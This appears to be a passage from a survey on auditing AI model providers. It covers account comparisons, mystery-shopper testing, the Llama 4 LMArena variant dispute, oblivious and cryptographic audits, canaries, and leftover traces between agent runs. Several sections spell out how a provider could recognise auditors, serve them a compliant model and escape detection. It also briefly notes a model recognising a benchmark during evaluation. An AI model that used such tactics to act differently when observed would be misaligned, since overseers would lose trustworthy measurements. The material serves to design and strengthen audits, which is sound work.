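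Testing can also detect text left over from earlier sessions. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) used an MMD test to compare each of nine models in fresh conversations with the same model in long ones. The test detected a difference in 55% to 100% of repetitions, depending on the model. Asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B picked 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. If a provider presented a session as fresh but it contained a long earlier conversation, a few hundred trivial questions might reveal it. A single stored memory would probably be much harder to detect. Some models' answers also change less, and random-number questions flagged only 28% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's long conversations.

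Comparing billed input tokens is an even easier check. If the same message is billed as 12 tokens on the new account and 90 on the old one, something has added text. Equal counts are weaker evidence, since Parikh found five models that stated the correct date although nobody had told them and the bill showed no extra tokens. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) adds that matching counts show that the tokenizer and prompt format are the same, but not that the model is, and that some endpoints return no counts at all.

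Even a clear difference between one old account and one new account doesn't show that account history caused it, since experiments and sticky routing can also make two accounts differ. Sending thousands more prompts won't help, because they would all come from the same two accounts. The evaluator needs several accounts of each kind, and the permutation test has to shuffle whole accounts between the groups, not single answers. With three accounts of each kind there are 20 possible groupings, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1. With four of each there are 70, and the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

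If the test finds no difference, the evaluator should report how large a difference would have to be for the test to detect it. One way to measure this is to add a one-line system prompt to half the requests from a single account and see how often the test detects the change.

### What matching answers leave open

Closed models have no trusted reference copy outside the company that made them. For a reseller, the official API can serve as the reference. *KBF* (2026) compares a suspect service with the official one in this way. That doesn't help when the official API is itself in question. If OpenAI moved every account to a weaker model, an old account and a new one would still match. An evaluator can save answers from the day of a model's release and compare later ones with them, but a difference would show only that something had changed, not whether the cause was a cheaper model, a new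 filter or a bug fix.

Matching answers to harmless prompts are also weak evidence that two accounts will match on prompts that trigger a filter. Adding a few questions about viruses to a general test isn't enough, because the MMD is an average over prompts. If the accounts differ on one prompt in 50, averaging shrinks the difference to a fiftieth of its size. Evaluators should test each sensitive subject separately and compare refusal rates directly. Risky prompts can get an account restricted, which would create the difference that the test is meant to detect. Evaluators should therefore send these prompts last, from accounts they can do without.

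Finally, two accounts that reach the same weights can still get different answers, because the service also includes the numerical precision, system prompt, filters, sampling settings, output limits and routing. The model's name doesn't specify any of these, and the Llama 4 Maverick endpoint shows that it doesn't always specify the weights either. Through OpenRouter, Parikh was billed 1,247 input tokens for a one-line question to Grok 4.7, against 12 for GPT-4o. Most of those tokens came from cache on later calls, so they were probably a fixed block of text added by either OpenRouter or xAI, which makes Grok. Someone who reached the same weights without that text could get a different safety score under the same model name.

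Evaluators should name the endpoint, route, settings and dates when they publish a result, and should not claim that it describes every service that uses the model's name. Attestation, a signed hardware report of which code is running, could give stronger evidence, but a report covering only the weights would not show a changed system prompt or filter.

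## Artificial Analysis: anonymous accounts and a ban on special treatment

Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm behind the Endpoint Accuracy Index, has published rules against evaluator fingerprinting, which means recognising an evaluator's traffic by its account, key, network address, prompts or pattern of use. The firm also tests from accounts that don't carry its name. Comparing two accounts can reveal special treatment only if the provider doesn't know that the same evaluator holds both. Otherwise, the provider can give both accounts the better service, and their answers will match.

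### Private endpoints and mystery shoppers

AI companies sometimes give Artificial Analysis a private endpoint for testing a model. The firm's founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, explained the problem with this on the Latent Space podcast in January 2026 (*Artificial Analysis*, 2026). Hill-Smith said it was "totally possible" that the model behind such an endpoint was not the one the company served to the public. The firm couldn't tell from the private endpoint alone.

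Artificial Analysis has a "mystery shopper policy". Like a mystery shopper who poses as an ordinary customer to check a store's service, the firm registers accounts that are not on its own domain and runs both its intelligence tests and its speed tests from them. It tells the AI companies about the practice but not which accounts it uses. According to Hill-Smith, none of them has objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat. That is plausible, though a company that intended to cheat would be unlikely to object in public.

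The firm also sells private benchmarking to AI companies, although nobody pays for a place on its public website. It may therefore have to accuse a customer of cheating, which is easier with written rules that apply to everyone.

### What the Integrity Terms forbid

The "Integrity Terms" section of Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* requires providers to serve the firm's requests on the same public configuration that any ordinary developer would get.

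| Subject | What the terms require |
|---|---|
| Identification | No recognising the firm's traffic by account, key, IP address, request headers, payloads or traffic patterns and then serving it differently |
| Resources | No separate hardware, capacity pools, priority queues or regions that aren't generally available |
| Model | No model, numerical precision, context length or configuration that differs from the public offer under the same name |
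| Load | No batch size or concurrency that ordinary traffic on the endpoint doesn't get |
| Confirmation | On request, the provider states the model version, precision and context length, and confirms that they match the public offer |
| People | Every employee, contractor, adviser or affiliate who knows about the measurement complies |

Headers are technical details attached to a request, such as which software library sent it, and the payload is the content of the request. The identification clause forbids recognising the firm and then treating it differently. It allows recognition alone, which would be impractical to ban because a provider has to know whom to bill.

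Without the load clause, a provider could run exactly the advertised model on its usual hardware and still show the firm speeds that ordinary customers would never get. It could do this by putting the firm's requests in smaller batches, which gives each request more of the chip.

Features open to all developers on equal terms, such as caching or a published faster tier, don't break the rules unless the provider applies them selectively to the firm.

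The confirmation clause is weaker than the bans because it relies on the provider's word. The terms include no right to inspect servers or logs. Providers acknowledge the terms "by submitting endpoints", so it is also unclear whether the terms bind a provider when the firm tests an endpoint that nobody submitted.

### Identical requests from two accounts

To enforce the terms, Artificial Analysis frequently checks every endpoint it measures for consistency. It sends each endpoint identical payloads from its main account and from independent test accounts, which it creates and uses as an ordinary developer would. Reserved hardware, a better model or a smaller batch would each improve the main account's results, so the comparison can detect a breach of any of the four bans, but it can't show which one the provider broke.

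If the results are "materially different", which the terms don't define, the firm investigates before drawing conclusions. This is sensible because a customer experiment or sticky routing could produce the same gap.

The threshold for accuracy probably has to be quite high. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes GDP.pdf, a test with 100 tasks based on long professional documents. The firm runs each task five times, for a total of 500 attempts per model. If a model passes about half of them and the attempts are independent, the true gap between two accounts would have to be about nine percentage points for the firm to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The firm would detect a switch to a much stronger model, but not slightly higher numerical precision. Speed should be easier to check because the firm measures it every six hours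 and averages the 20 results from five days.

As sanctions, the firm may withhold, delay or remove the affected results. It may also measure again from a standard account and publish those figures, remove the endpoint or the provider from its listings, suspend the provider from every leaderboard, or disclose publicly what happened. It needs only reasonable suspicion to take any of these steps. The terms mention no fines or damages, so the sanctions depend on the firm's audience for their effect.

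As of early December 2026, Artificial Analysis has apparently not published a violation by any provider. This is only weak evidence that providers comply, because the firm may have settled cases privately, as the terms allow, or its checks may have missed violations.

Artificial Analysis does publish unflattering results about providers' accuracy. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) found that 24 of 103 endpoints scored below the firm's own copy of the model by a statistically significant margin, where chance alone would produce about three. The index doesn't compare accounts, so these are not findings of special treatment. The firm attributes such gaps to compressed weights, custom software, output limits and bugs. If some providers did favour the firm's account, customers would face more than 24 substandard endpoints.

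### The Llama 4 variant on LMArena

The best-known dispute over a tester receiving a different model from the public involved Meta and LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. LMArena was previously called Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. Meta did not need fingerprinting, because it supplied the special version itself. In April 2025, it released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised the model's LMArena score of 1417, which put it in second place.

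The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that, according to the fine print, Meta had given LMArena an "experimental chat version" of Maverick optimised for conversation. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, which showed that the experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the released version to its site, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version came 32nd.

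LMArena said in a statement that Meta had misread its policy and should have made the customisation clearer, and it promised to update its rules (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had now released its open version. Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules at the time.

Nobody disputes that the two versions differed, since Meta's own documents said so. The evidence for other accusations is weaker. A rumour spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied this and attributed the uneven quality to implementations that still needed stabilising. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks,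 as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His claim carries some weight because he had been at Meta for more than a decade, but he made it while leaving to found his own company. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, goes further and writes that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

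The Integrity Terms might not have prohibited this. They forbid serving a different model under the same name, but LMArena listed Meta's variant as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Meta nevertheless credited the score to Maverick in its press release. A ban on special treatment should therefore also cover how the provider advertises the result.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena had a wider problem. From January to March 2025, they collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site and looked for models under private aliases. They counted 27 from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta's total was 43 including LMArena's separate leaderboard for image understanding.

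A provider that can test N variants privately and publish only the best score gains an advantage:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

Here β̂ₖ is the measured score of variant k, and E is again an average. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of ten scores averages about 1.5σ above the mean, and the highest of 27 about 2σ.

LMArena answered the paper point by point in Arena's *Our response*:

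| Claim | Evidence from Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing raises scores substantially | A simulation | The spread in the simulation was arbitrary; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks as votes come in |
| Identical models can get different scores | Two copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them | The confidence intervals overlap |
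| Large companies get preferential access | Uneven counts, and no private models from academic labs | Any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows |
| The policy was unstated | Conversations with the organisers and the private aliases | The policy has been public since March 2024 |

The count of private variants is an observation, and LMArena didn't dispute it in its reply. The 100-point figure repeated in news reports is much less reliable. Singh and colleagues give it in a summary as the gain from ten variants, but their main text reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. The two figures can't both be right under the same assumptions, because testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum.

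The two sides also seem to mean different things by the advantage. Part of σ is luck in who happened to vote, and new votes remove that part, as LMArena argues. The rest reflects real differences in how much voters like each variant. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps a company find its most popular version. Singh and colleagues see this as rewarding companies for tuning a model to the site's voters, which may not make it better at anything else.

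Both are right about the identical copies. Scores that differ only by luck should have overlapping intervals, and a provider exploits that luck by publishing the higher of two scores.

LMArena also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison, who quotes this reply, objects that LMArena is ignoring companies' incentive to submit dozens of models and quietly drop those that score poorly. The policy had also just failed, since Maverick's score of 1417 came from a model the public couldn't use.

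Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The paper's lead authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies it criticises and had submitted models to LMArena, as the paper discloses. LMArena was defending its own ranking, but it promised some changes, including marking a model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in after release. The label applies only if the company tested more than ten variants in parallel, so a company can avoid it by testing only ten.

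### How a provider could recognise an anonymous account

Anonymous accounts are useful mainly because they need no cooperation from the provider, but the provider could still identify the evaluator from many clues other than the account name, which is their main weakness.

The prompts are the most obvious of these. In its intelligence methodology, Artificial Analysis publishes the full instructions for AA-Briefcase, its test of office work. This is good scientific practice, but a provider could search incoming requests for that text. The GDP.pdf tasks are public too. Other people also run public tests, so a matching request may have come from someone else, but a provider could still give better service to anyone who sends the questions. The terms forbid this because they cover identification by payload, but comparing accounts can't detect it.

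A provider can see an evaluator's private questions once they have been sent to its model. Artificial Analysis has a private set of 657 business automation tasks. After the firm's main account has sent them, a provider that keeps logs could flag any other account that sends the same ones. Using the same tasks on both accounts makes the comparison fair but also links the accounts. The firm could send the tasks from the anonymous account first. It could also give each account different tasks and compare the averages, though this adds noise. Some auditors instead hide their questions among ordinary requests.

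Timing and location could also give away an anonymous account. According to its performance methodology, Artificial Analysis runs its speed benchmark every six hours from a single Google Cloud region, always under concurrent load, so a provider could easily spot an anonymous account that did the same. The firm says it uses its test accounts as an ordinary developer would, which presumably means varying the schedule and region.

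Anonymous accounts have the same access as ordinary customers, so they can't reach unreleased models. An evaluator who tests before release can label the result provisional and repeat the test anonymously on launch day. That retest isn't possible for models that stay restricted to approved customers, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

Anonymous testing may also conflict with a provider's identity checks or terms of use. A staff member who signs up under their own name with a personal email address isn't lying, but the provider could look the name up. If the provider asks which organisation is behind the account, the staff member can't answer honestly and stay anonymous. Artificial Analysis reduces the risk by announcing the practice in advance, and its standing in the industry makes it awkward for providers to object. A university group can't count on providers being as tolerant, so it should get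 written permission to use unnamed accounts. Safety evaluators need that permission most, because their prompts can get an account suspended.

### Adapting the ban for safety tests

The Integrity Terms suit tests of speed and accuracy better than tests of safety. Taken literally, a rule that the evaluator always gets the ordinary public configuration would forbid the approved, less restricted access that some safety tests need. A safety evaluator should instead ban undisclosed special treatment and require the provider to list every exemption it has applied.

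Artificial Analysis leaves requests blocked for safety reasons out of its endpoint error rate, which is reasonable for measuring reliability. A safety evaluator, however, has to count these blocks separately for each account.

Most evaluators also can't threaten a provider with removal from a popular leaderboard. A small team's contract could instead give it the right to publish any unexplained gap between the results from its named and unnamed accounts, and the right to see the provider's routing and filter records for both. The team should request the records of the unnamed accounts only after the test is over, because the request would identify them.

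## Audits designed for a provider that adapts to the auditor

A contractual ban on special treatment works only if someone can detect a breach. Breaches are hardest to detect when the provider recognises audit questions, answers them with a compliant model and serves everyone else a different one. Anonymous accounts don't help in this case, because the provider identifies the audit from its questions.

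Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars. Its software detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, where the software did not recognise a test, as *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts.

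Ferrara applies the regulators' term "defeat device" to an AI system when something detects an evaluation, the system's behaviour changes without disclosure, and the change improves the result on the test's stated criterion. A filter that openly refuses a request is not a defeat device. The paper's opening example, the Llama 4 variant on LMArena, fits the definition poorly because nothing had to detect a test. To find defeat devices, Ferrara suggests varying one possible cue at a time, such as the format of the question, and looking for an abrupt change in behaviour. This method can find only cues that the auditor thinks to vary.

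Meta's handling of its public ad library is a closer parallel. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation, which found that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam ads, although Meta had not adopted systematic filtering.

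### How few answers a provider has to change

Godinot and colleagues study a regulator that audits a classifier, a model that makes yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The regulator measures the demographic parity gap d, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. The provider passes if the gap is at most a tolerance ε.

Changing one answer moves the gap by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit. To pass, a provider that knows the audit questions therefore has to change at least

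m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. Suppose an audit covers 200 men and 200 women, and the model approves 60% of the men and 48% of the women. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the provider has to change only 14 of the 400 answers. Hiding a single point takes two.

To catch this, the auditor can include canaries, which are questions whose real answers it already knows, for instance because it has asked them through the public service. If the provider changes m of n answers and the audit contains k canaries, then

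P(caught) = 1 − (1 − q m/n)^k

where q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a canary. With 20 canaries and q = 0.8, the auditor has a 43% chance of catching the 14 changes and an 8% chance of catching the two.

### Reading an answer without revealing which one

Private information retrieval lets someone read one entry in a database without the owner learning which one. The simplest method is to download the whole database. Chor, Goldreich and colleagues note in *Private Information Retrieval* that complete privacy requires this when there is only one database. Newer systems transfer less data with encryption that the owner can't feasibly break.

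In a toy version, the provider holds four labels (1, 0, 1 and 1), and the auditor wants the third. The auditor picks a secret number, 7, and keeps only the last two digits of every result. For each position, it picks a random number a and calculates b, which is 7a plus or minus a small error. For the third position, it also adds 50 to b.

| Position | a | b | How the auditor calculates b | Provider's label |
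|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 85 | 84 + 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 33 | 30 | 31 − 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 58 | 57 | 6 + 1 + 50 | 1 |
| 4 | 91 | 38 | 37 + 1 | 1 |

The auditor sends only a and b. The provider adds up the pairs whose label is 1, which gives 61 for a and 80 for b, and sends back these two totals. The auditor multiplies 61 by 7 to get 427, drops the first digit to get 27, and subtracts this from 80 to get 53. Since 53 is close to 50, the third label is 1. If the label had been 0, the result would have been 2.

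The small errors make it hard for the provider to work out the secret number. In this example the provider could try all hundred possibilities, so real systems use a long list of secret numbers.

### The oblivious audit

Godinot and colleagues use this technique to hide which answers count:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set of N questions that represents the people the system serves.
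2. The provider runs its model on all N questions and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that fixes the list of answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks n questions at random, including some canaries, and reads their answers through private information retrieval. It can check that they come from the list fixed by the digest.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares the canaries with the answers it already has.

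The provider can no longer change only the answers that the auditor will read. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by changing

m = (|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, where d is now the gap in the candidate set and N_min is the size of its smaller group. The square root is a safety margin in case the auditor happens to draw an unfavourable sample.

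Retrieval takes little time or network traffic. Reading one entry from a 128 KiB database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic. With an 8 GiB database, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. These figures exclude the one-time preparation. The provider also has to run its model on N questions instead of n.

For their experiments, Godinot and colleagues trained models on three public datasets, which cover credit-card defaults, reoffending by criminal defendants (COMPAS) and hate speech on Twitter (HateDay). The candidate set was twice the size of the audit set, and the provider wanted to hide half of its gap with an 80% chance of passing. Four of the seven settings show the range of results:

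| Dataset and groups | Changed answers, ordinary audit | Changed answers, oblivious audit | Caught with 50 canaries, ordinary audit | Caught with 50 canaries, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, education | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These results come from putting each model's measured gap into the formulas, not from running audits against a cheating provider. In the HateDay setting, the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up 8% of the candidate set, so a provider could hide half the gap with very few changes.

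The improvement in detection is probably smaller than the table suggests. In all seven settings, the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so no number of changes could satisfy the formula. The paper instead assumes that the provider removes its whole gap, and mentions this only for "some configurations". But the formula gives a sufficient number of changes, and fewer may be enough. For COMPAS and race, a standard normal approximation suggests that about 94 changes would give the provider an 80% chance of passing. With 20 canaries, the auditor would then catch the provider about 42% of the time, compared with 60% in the paper and 37% in an ordinary audit. If the provider accepted a 50% chance of passing, it would change roughly the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the oblivious audit would catch it no more often.

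The auditor could also hide its choice by downloading the whole list. The largest candidate set had 36,450 yes-or-no answers, which fit in less than 5 KB, so the case for private retrieval depends on protecting the provider's secrets. Private information retrieval hides the auditor's choice from the provider, but keeping the unselected answers from the auditor takes a stronger technique called oblivious transfer. Godinot and colleagues argue that the auditor learns only the answers it selects, but in the system they use, each reply seems to cover a whole column of the provider's table, so the auditor could probably decrypt other answers too.

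### Checking answers against what the auditor knows

An auditor needs some outside knowledge, because yes-or-no answers alone contain no sign of manipulation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors on small classifiers whose developer sometimes returned the answer to a different input. Detectors that saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the model's raw scores and internal layers raised the average result to about 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This access would probably help less against a provider that had replaced the whole model with a compliant one, since the provider could hand over the compliant model's genuine internals.

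*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that relies on the auditor's knowledge of the correct answers. The auditor collects its own labelled dataset and suspects manipulation if the provider's answers contain too many errors. The provider's best response is to change as few answers as possible while still appearing fair. Choosing which answers to change is mathematically the same problem as repairing an unfair model, so the researchers used four published repair methods as attacks.

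The dataset must stay private, because a provider that knows which sets of answers the auditor would find believable can send one that is also fair. A set that is both believable and fair always exists in an audit worth running, since otherwise the auditor would know in advance that the provider would fail.

Secrecy isn't enough if the correct answers show no gap between the groups. In the paper's model, the auditor then cannot detect the manipulation, because the provider can make its answers fairer without making them less believable. The auditor's chances improve as the gap in its own labels grows relative to the error rate it tolerates.

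In experiments with US census data and celebrity photos, providers could hide unfairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then gave the auditor up to 5,000 questions and tolerated an error rate no higher than that of the most accurate model they had trained. Providers could then hide no unfairness when the task was to decide whether the person in a photo is smiling, but they could still hide some in the other three cases. Honest models make few mistakes about smiles, so extra errors are easy to notice, but on a harder task extra errors look like ordinary mistakes.

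This method needs no cryptography and no access to the provider's ordinary service. However, it compares the model's answers with the truth, while the auditor wants to know what answers customers get. Canaries are a stricter test if the auditor can collect them from the public service without the provider noticing, because a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input should match every one.

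### Letting the owner do most of the evaluation

In an interactive proof, a party with large resources convinces a checker that a claim is true, even though the checker doesn't trust that party and can do much less work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies this to claims about a model, such as "2% of its answers are harmful". The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

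The cost depends on how precise the verdict has to be. If the true rate is within a distance ε_c of the claim, the auditor should usually accept. If it is further away than ε_f, the auditor should usually reject. In between, either verdict is acceptable. The width of this middle zone is the tolerance gap:

g = ε_f − ε_c

If the auditor should accept errors of up to one percentage point and reject errors of more than three, the gap g is 0.02. The owner performs about 1/g² evaluations, or 2,500, and the auditor about 1/g, or 50.

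In the simplest version, the auditor picks a random sample of prompts and the owner reports whether the model's answer to each one was harmful. The auditor checks that the average matches the claim and repeats a random subset of the evaluations itself. If the claim is substantially false, the owner's list must contain false entries for the average to match. If at least 0.5% of the entries are false, 600 random checks will find at least one about 95% of the time. Measuring the rate of harmful answers without the owner's help takes more work because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

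The simple figures of 2,500 and 50 leave out constant factors, which can be large. With a 10% error allowance for the sampling step, the sample size in the paper's main proof is 100,000 for this example. That is still worthwhile for an auditor who has to do only hundreds of checks, particularly if each needs an expert's judgement.

The saving is smaller when the prompts come from real users, because the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² fresh prompts, even though it evaluates the answers to only 1/g of them. Generating the prompts with a program avoids this collection. A lottery result drawn after the owner has fixed the model can determine which prompts the program generates. The owner can then evaluate them once for any number of auditors. But the proof covers only the generated prompts, which may differ from what users ask.

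People also disagree about what counts as harmful. If the owner's and auditor's raters disagree on a share κ of yes-or-no judgements, this protocol requires the tolerance gap g to be larger than 2κ. At 5% disagreement, the gap must therefore be more than ten points. A gap of 20 points works, but both sides need about four times as many evaluations as they would if their raters always agreed. For harmlessness ratings, such disagreement may limit the method more than the cost of running the model does.

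### Free-form answers and conversations

Both fairness papers and the manipulation experiment by Goyal and colleagues concern models that answer yes or no. The theorems of Couteau and colleagues extend to chatbots if someone can turn each answer into a yes or no, or a score.

Using the oblivious audit on a chatbot would require the provider to generate and commit to a full written answer for every prompt in the candidate set. Storing 36,450 answers of 2,000 bytes each would take only about 73 MB. The auditor would then read and rate the answers it had selected.

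Canaries are harder to use with a chatbot because it can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the detection formula treats every mismatch as manipulation. Suppose an honest provider's model refuses 2% of prompts on one occasion and answers them on another. With 50 canaries, the auditor would wrongly accuse the provider 64% of the time. To avoid this, the auditor would need several answers to each canary from both the public service and the committed list, and a statistical test to compare them.

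Conversations are harder still, because the auditor's next message often depends on the model's last answer. If an auditor prepares ten possible follow-ups at each step of a five-turn conversation, the provider has to generate 11,111 answers to cover every path. An auditor can avoid this by writing both sides of the earlier turns, so that the conversation becomes one long prompt. This would test how the model continues the conversation, but not whether it would have reached that point itself. For an agent that uses tools, the auditor would also have to specify the result of every search and command in advance.

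With private inference, the model would work directly on encrypted prompts, so the auditor wouldn't need a list and could follow up freely. Godinot and colleagues regard this as too slow and restrictive for now, and it would be especially demanding for a large language model.

### Whether the audited model is the deployed one

In an oblivious audit, the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, but it knows that the whole candidate set is for an audit. It can run the compliant model on all N questions, and the auditor will privately retrieve that model's answers. Only the canaries connect the answers in the set to what customers get. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can still manipulate the whole set.

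The canaries are hard to keep secret because the provider has the full candidate set. If the auditor sends them to the public service before the provider prepares its list, the provider can search its logs for questions from the set and give its real answers to only those. If the auditor sends them afterwards, the provider can watch for questions from the set and answer them with the compliant model. The reported detection rates are based on the assumption that the provider fails to recognise a canary 80% of the time. If it failed only 10% of the time, the 90% detection rate for COMPAS and race would drop to about 25%.

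The auditor might solve this by building the candidate set entirely from prompts that customers had already sent, and getting some of those customers to privately share the answers they received. Every prompt would then appear in the logs, so the logs wouldn't reveal which answers the auditor had. The prompts would need careful screening for personal information.

Keeping the questions secret until the provider has fixed its model matters even if the provider serves everyone the same model. Otherwise, the provider could train many similar models and deploy the one that looks best on the candidate set. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) calls this soft manipulation and points out that even retraining the chosen model from the same code and data would not reveal it. Auditors could detect it if the provider registered in advance how it would choose a model and they also inspected the code and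 data.

Unfamiliar questions also help auditors detect swapped models. Wang and colleagues, whose *AgentProv* test compares models' choices of tools, considered a provider that recognises the test questions and replays the genuine model's answers. The test can't detect the swap on those questions, but it can on questions the provider hasn't seen.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) connects the audit more directly to the public service and works for free-form text. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and waits until it has the answers before asking for proof that the provider's calculations were close enough to those of the committed model. Rounding differences make an exact match impossible. In the paper's example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests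 and the test recognises only 1% of the cheating answers, with no false alarms. About 3,000 audited requests then give a 95% chance of catching the provider. The prototype reduced the server's throughput by less than 1%.

The method assumes that the provider can't tell the auditor from a customer when the request arrives. If it can, it will run the committed model for the auditor and another one for everyone else, and all its proofs will be valid. The paper also considers only providers that cheat to save or make money, whereas a provider hiding unsafe behaviour might be willing to pay extra. Letting every customer ask for a proof after receiving an answer would make both kinds of cheating riskier, because any customer's request might then be checked.

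## Remains of earlier agent runs

Even if a provider proves that it runs the same model for everyone, an evaluator's trials can affect one another when the model works as an agent. An agent searches the web, writes files, runs commands and calls other services over many steps. The changes it makes are outside the model, and often outside the account, so they can remain after the session ends.

Let wₖ be everything the agent's tools can reach when run k begins, such as files, databases, third-party accounts and web pages. The result of the run then follows the distribution

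P(yₖ | x, s, wₖ), where wₖ₊₁ depends on wₖ and on what the agent did in run k

The runs are separate trials only if wₖ is the same for every k in all respects that could change the result. Starting a fresh session clears the conversation but leaves the rest of w unchanged.

### Traces on the web

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that agents answer by searching the live web. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, by Han, Mankikar and colleagues, describes how a search can turn up a page that already contains the test question and its answer. Contamination can also occur between runs. An agent's searches and notes contain parts of the question and the agent's guesses at the answer. If the agent enters these on a site that makes visitors' input public, such as a forum or a shared document, a later agent searching for the same things could find them.

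An answer that was online from the start is in w₁, so every run is exposed to it, and an evaluator can look for it before the test. A trace from an earlier run appears only after the test begins, so it is not in w₁ and an evaluator can't find it beforehand. The trace may also contain a wrong guess, which would lower later scores. Switching to a new account doesn't remove the trace, because it is on the open web, where another laboratory's agents could also find it. In a July 2026 test at the UK's AISI, later runs found and used what an earlier run had left on a public site, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute now requires a justification for giving agents internet access.

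In March 2026 Anthropic lowered two BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6, as the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records. It discussed the changes in a post on evaluation awareness, since the model had recognised the benchmark in some runs. An improved check had flagged "unintended solutions" that the original check had missed:

| Set-up | Newly flagged | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
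|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 3 | Marked all three wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| One agent directing others | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the questions again; 8 were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |

The changelog doesn't divide these cases by cause, so the totals can't be used to calculate a rate of contamination between runs. Whatever the cause, each correction had a small effect on the score, removing three correct answers, or about 0.24 points.

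The method of correction mattered more. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the second score would have been about 85.9%, and its lead over the single agent would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8. Rerunning the questions is fairer, because a model that came across a leak might have solved the question without it. But the list of blocked pages for the rerun has to include anything the first attempt left behind. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so its scores for the others may still be slightly too high.

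The card describes the checks in more detail for another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic blocked a list of pages in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. A second Claude model then read every transcript, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. This should work well for pages that openly discuss the benchmark, but a trace from an earlier run is probably harder to spot because it may look like an ordinary web page.

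### What agent interfaces keep

Providers store much of what an agent can reach. The table draws on OpenAI's data controls page, OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, Anthropic's *Code execution tool* and Google's *Interactions API*. The lifetime it gives for Claude's uploaded files comes from third-party documentation, Agno's *Code Execution Tool*. A container is an isolated virtual computer in which the model runs code, and a vector store is a search index built from uploaded files.

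| Stored item | How long it lasts | How it can enter a later run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI response | 30 days by default | A request links to it |
| OpenAI conversation | Until the developer deletes it | A request names it |
| OpenAI uploaded file | Until the developer deletes it or a set expiry date passes | A request or an index includes it |
| OpenAI vector store | Until the developer deletes it | The agent searches it |
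| OpenAI container | 20 minutes without use | A request names it or continues a conversation that used it |
| Claude container | 30 days from creation | A request names it |
| Claude uploaded file | Until the developer deletes it | A request includes it |
| Gemini interaction | 55 days on the paid tier, one day on the free tier | A request links to it |

By July 2026, paying Gemini customers could also choose storage periods of 7, 14 or 28 days, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026). Developers can turn off storage for Gemini's interactions, as they can for OpenAI's responses, but Google requires storage for tasks that run in the background.

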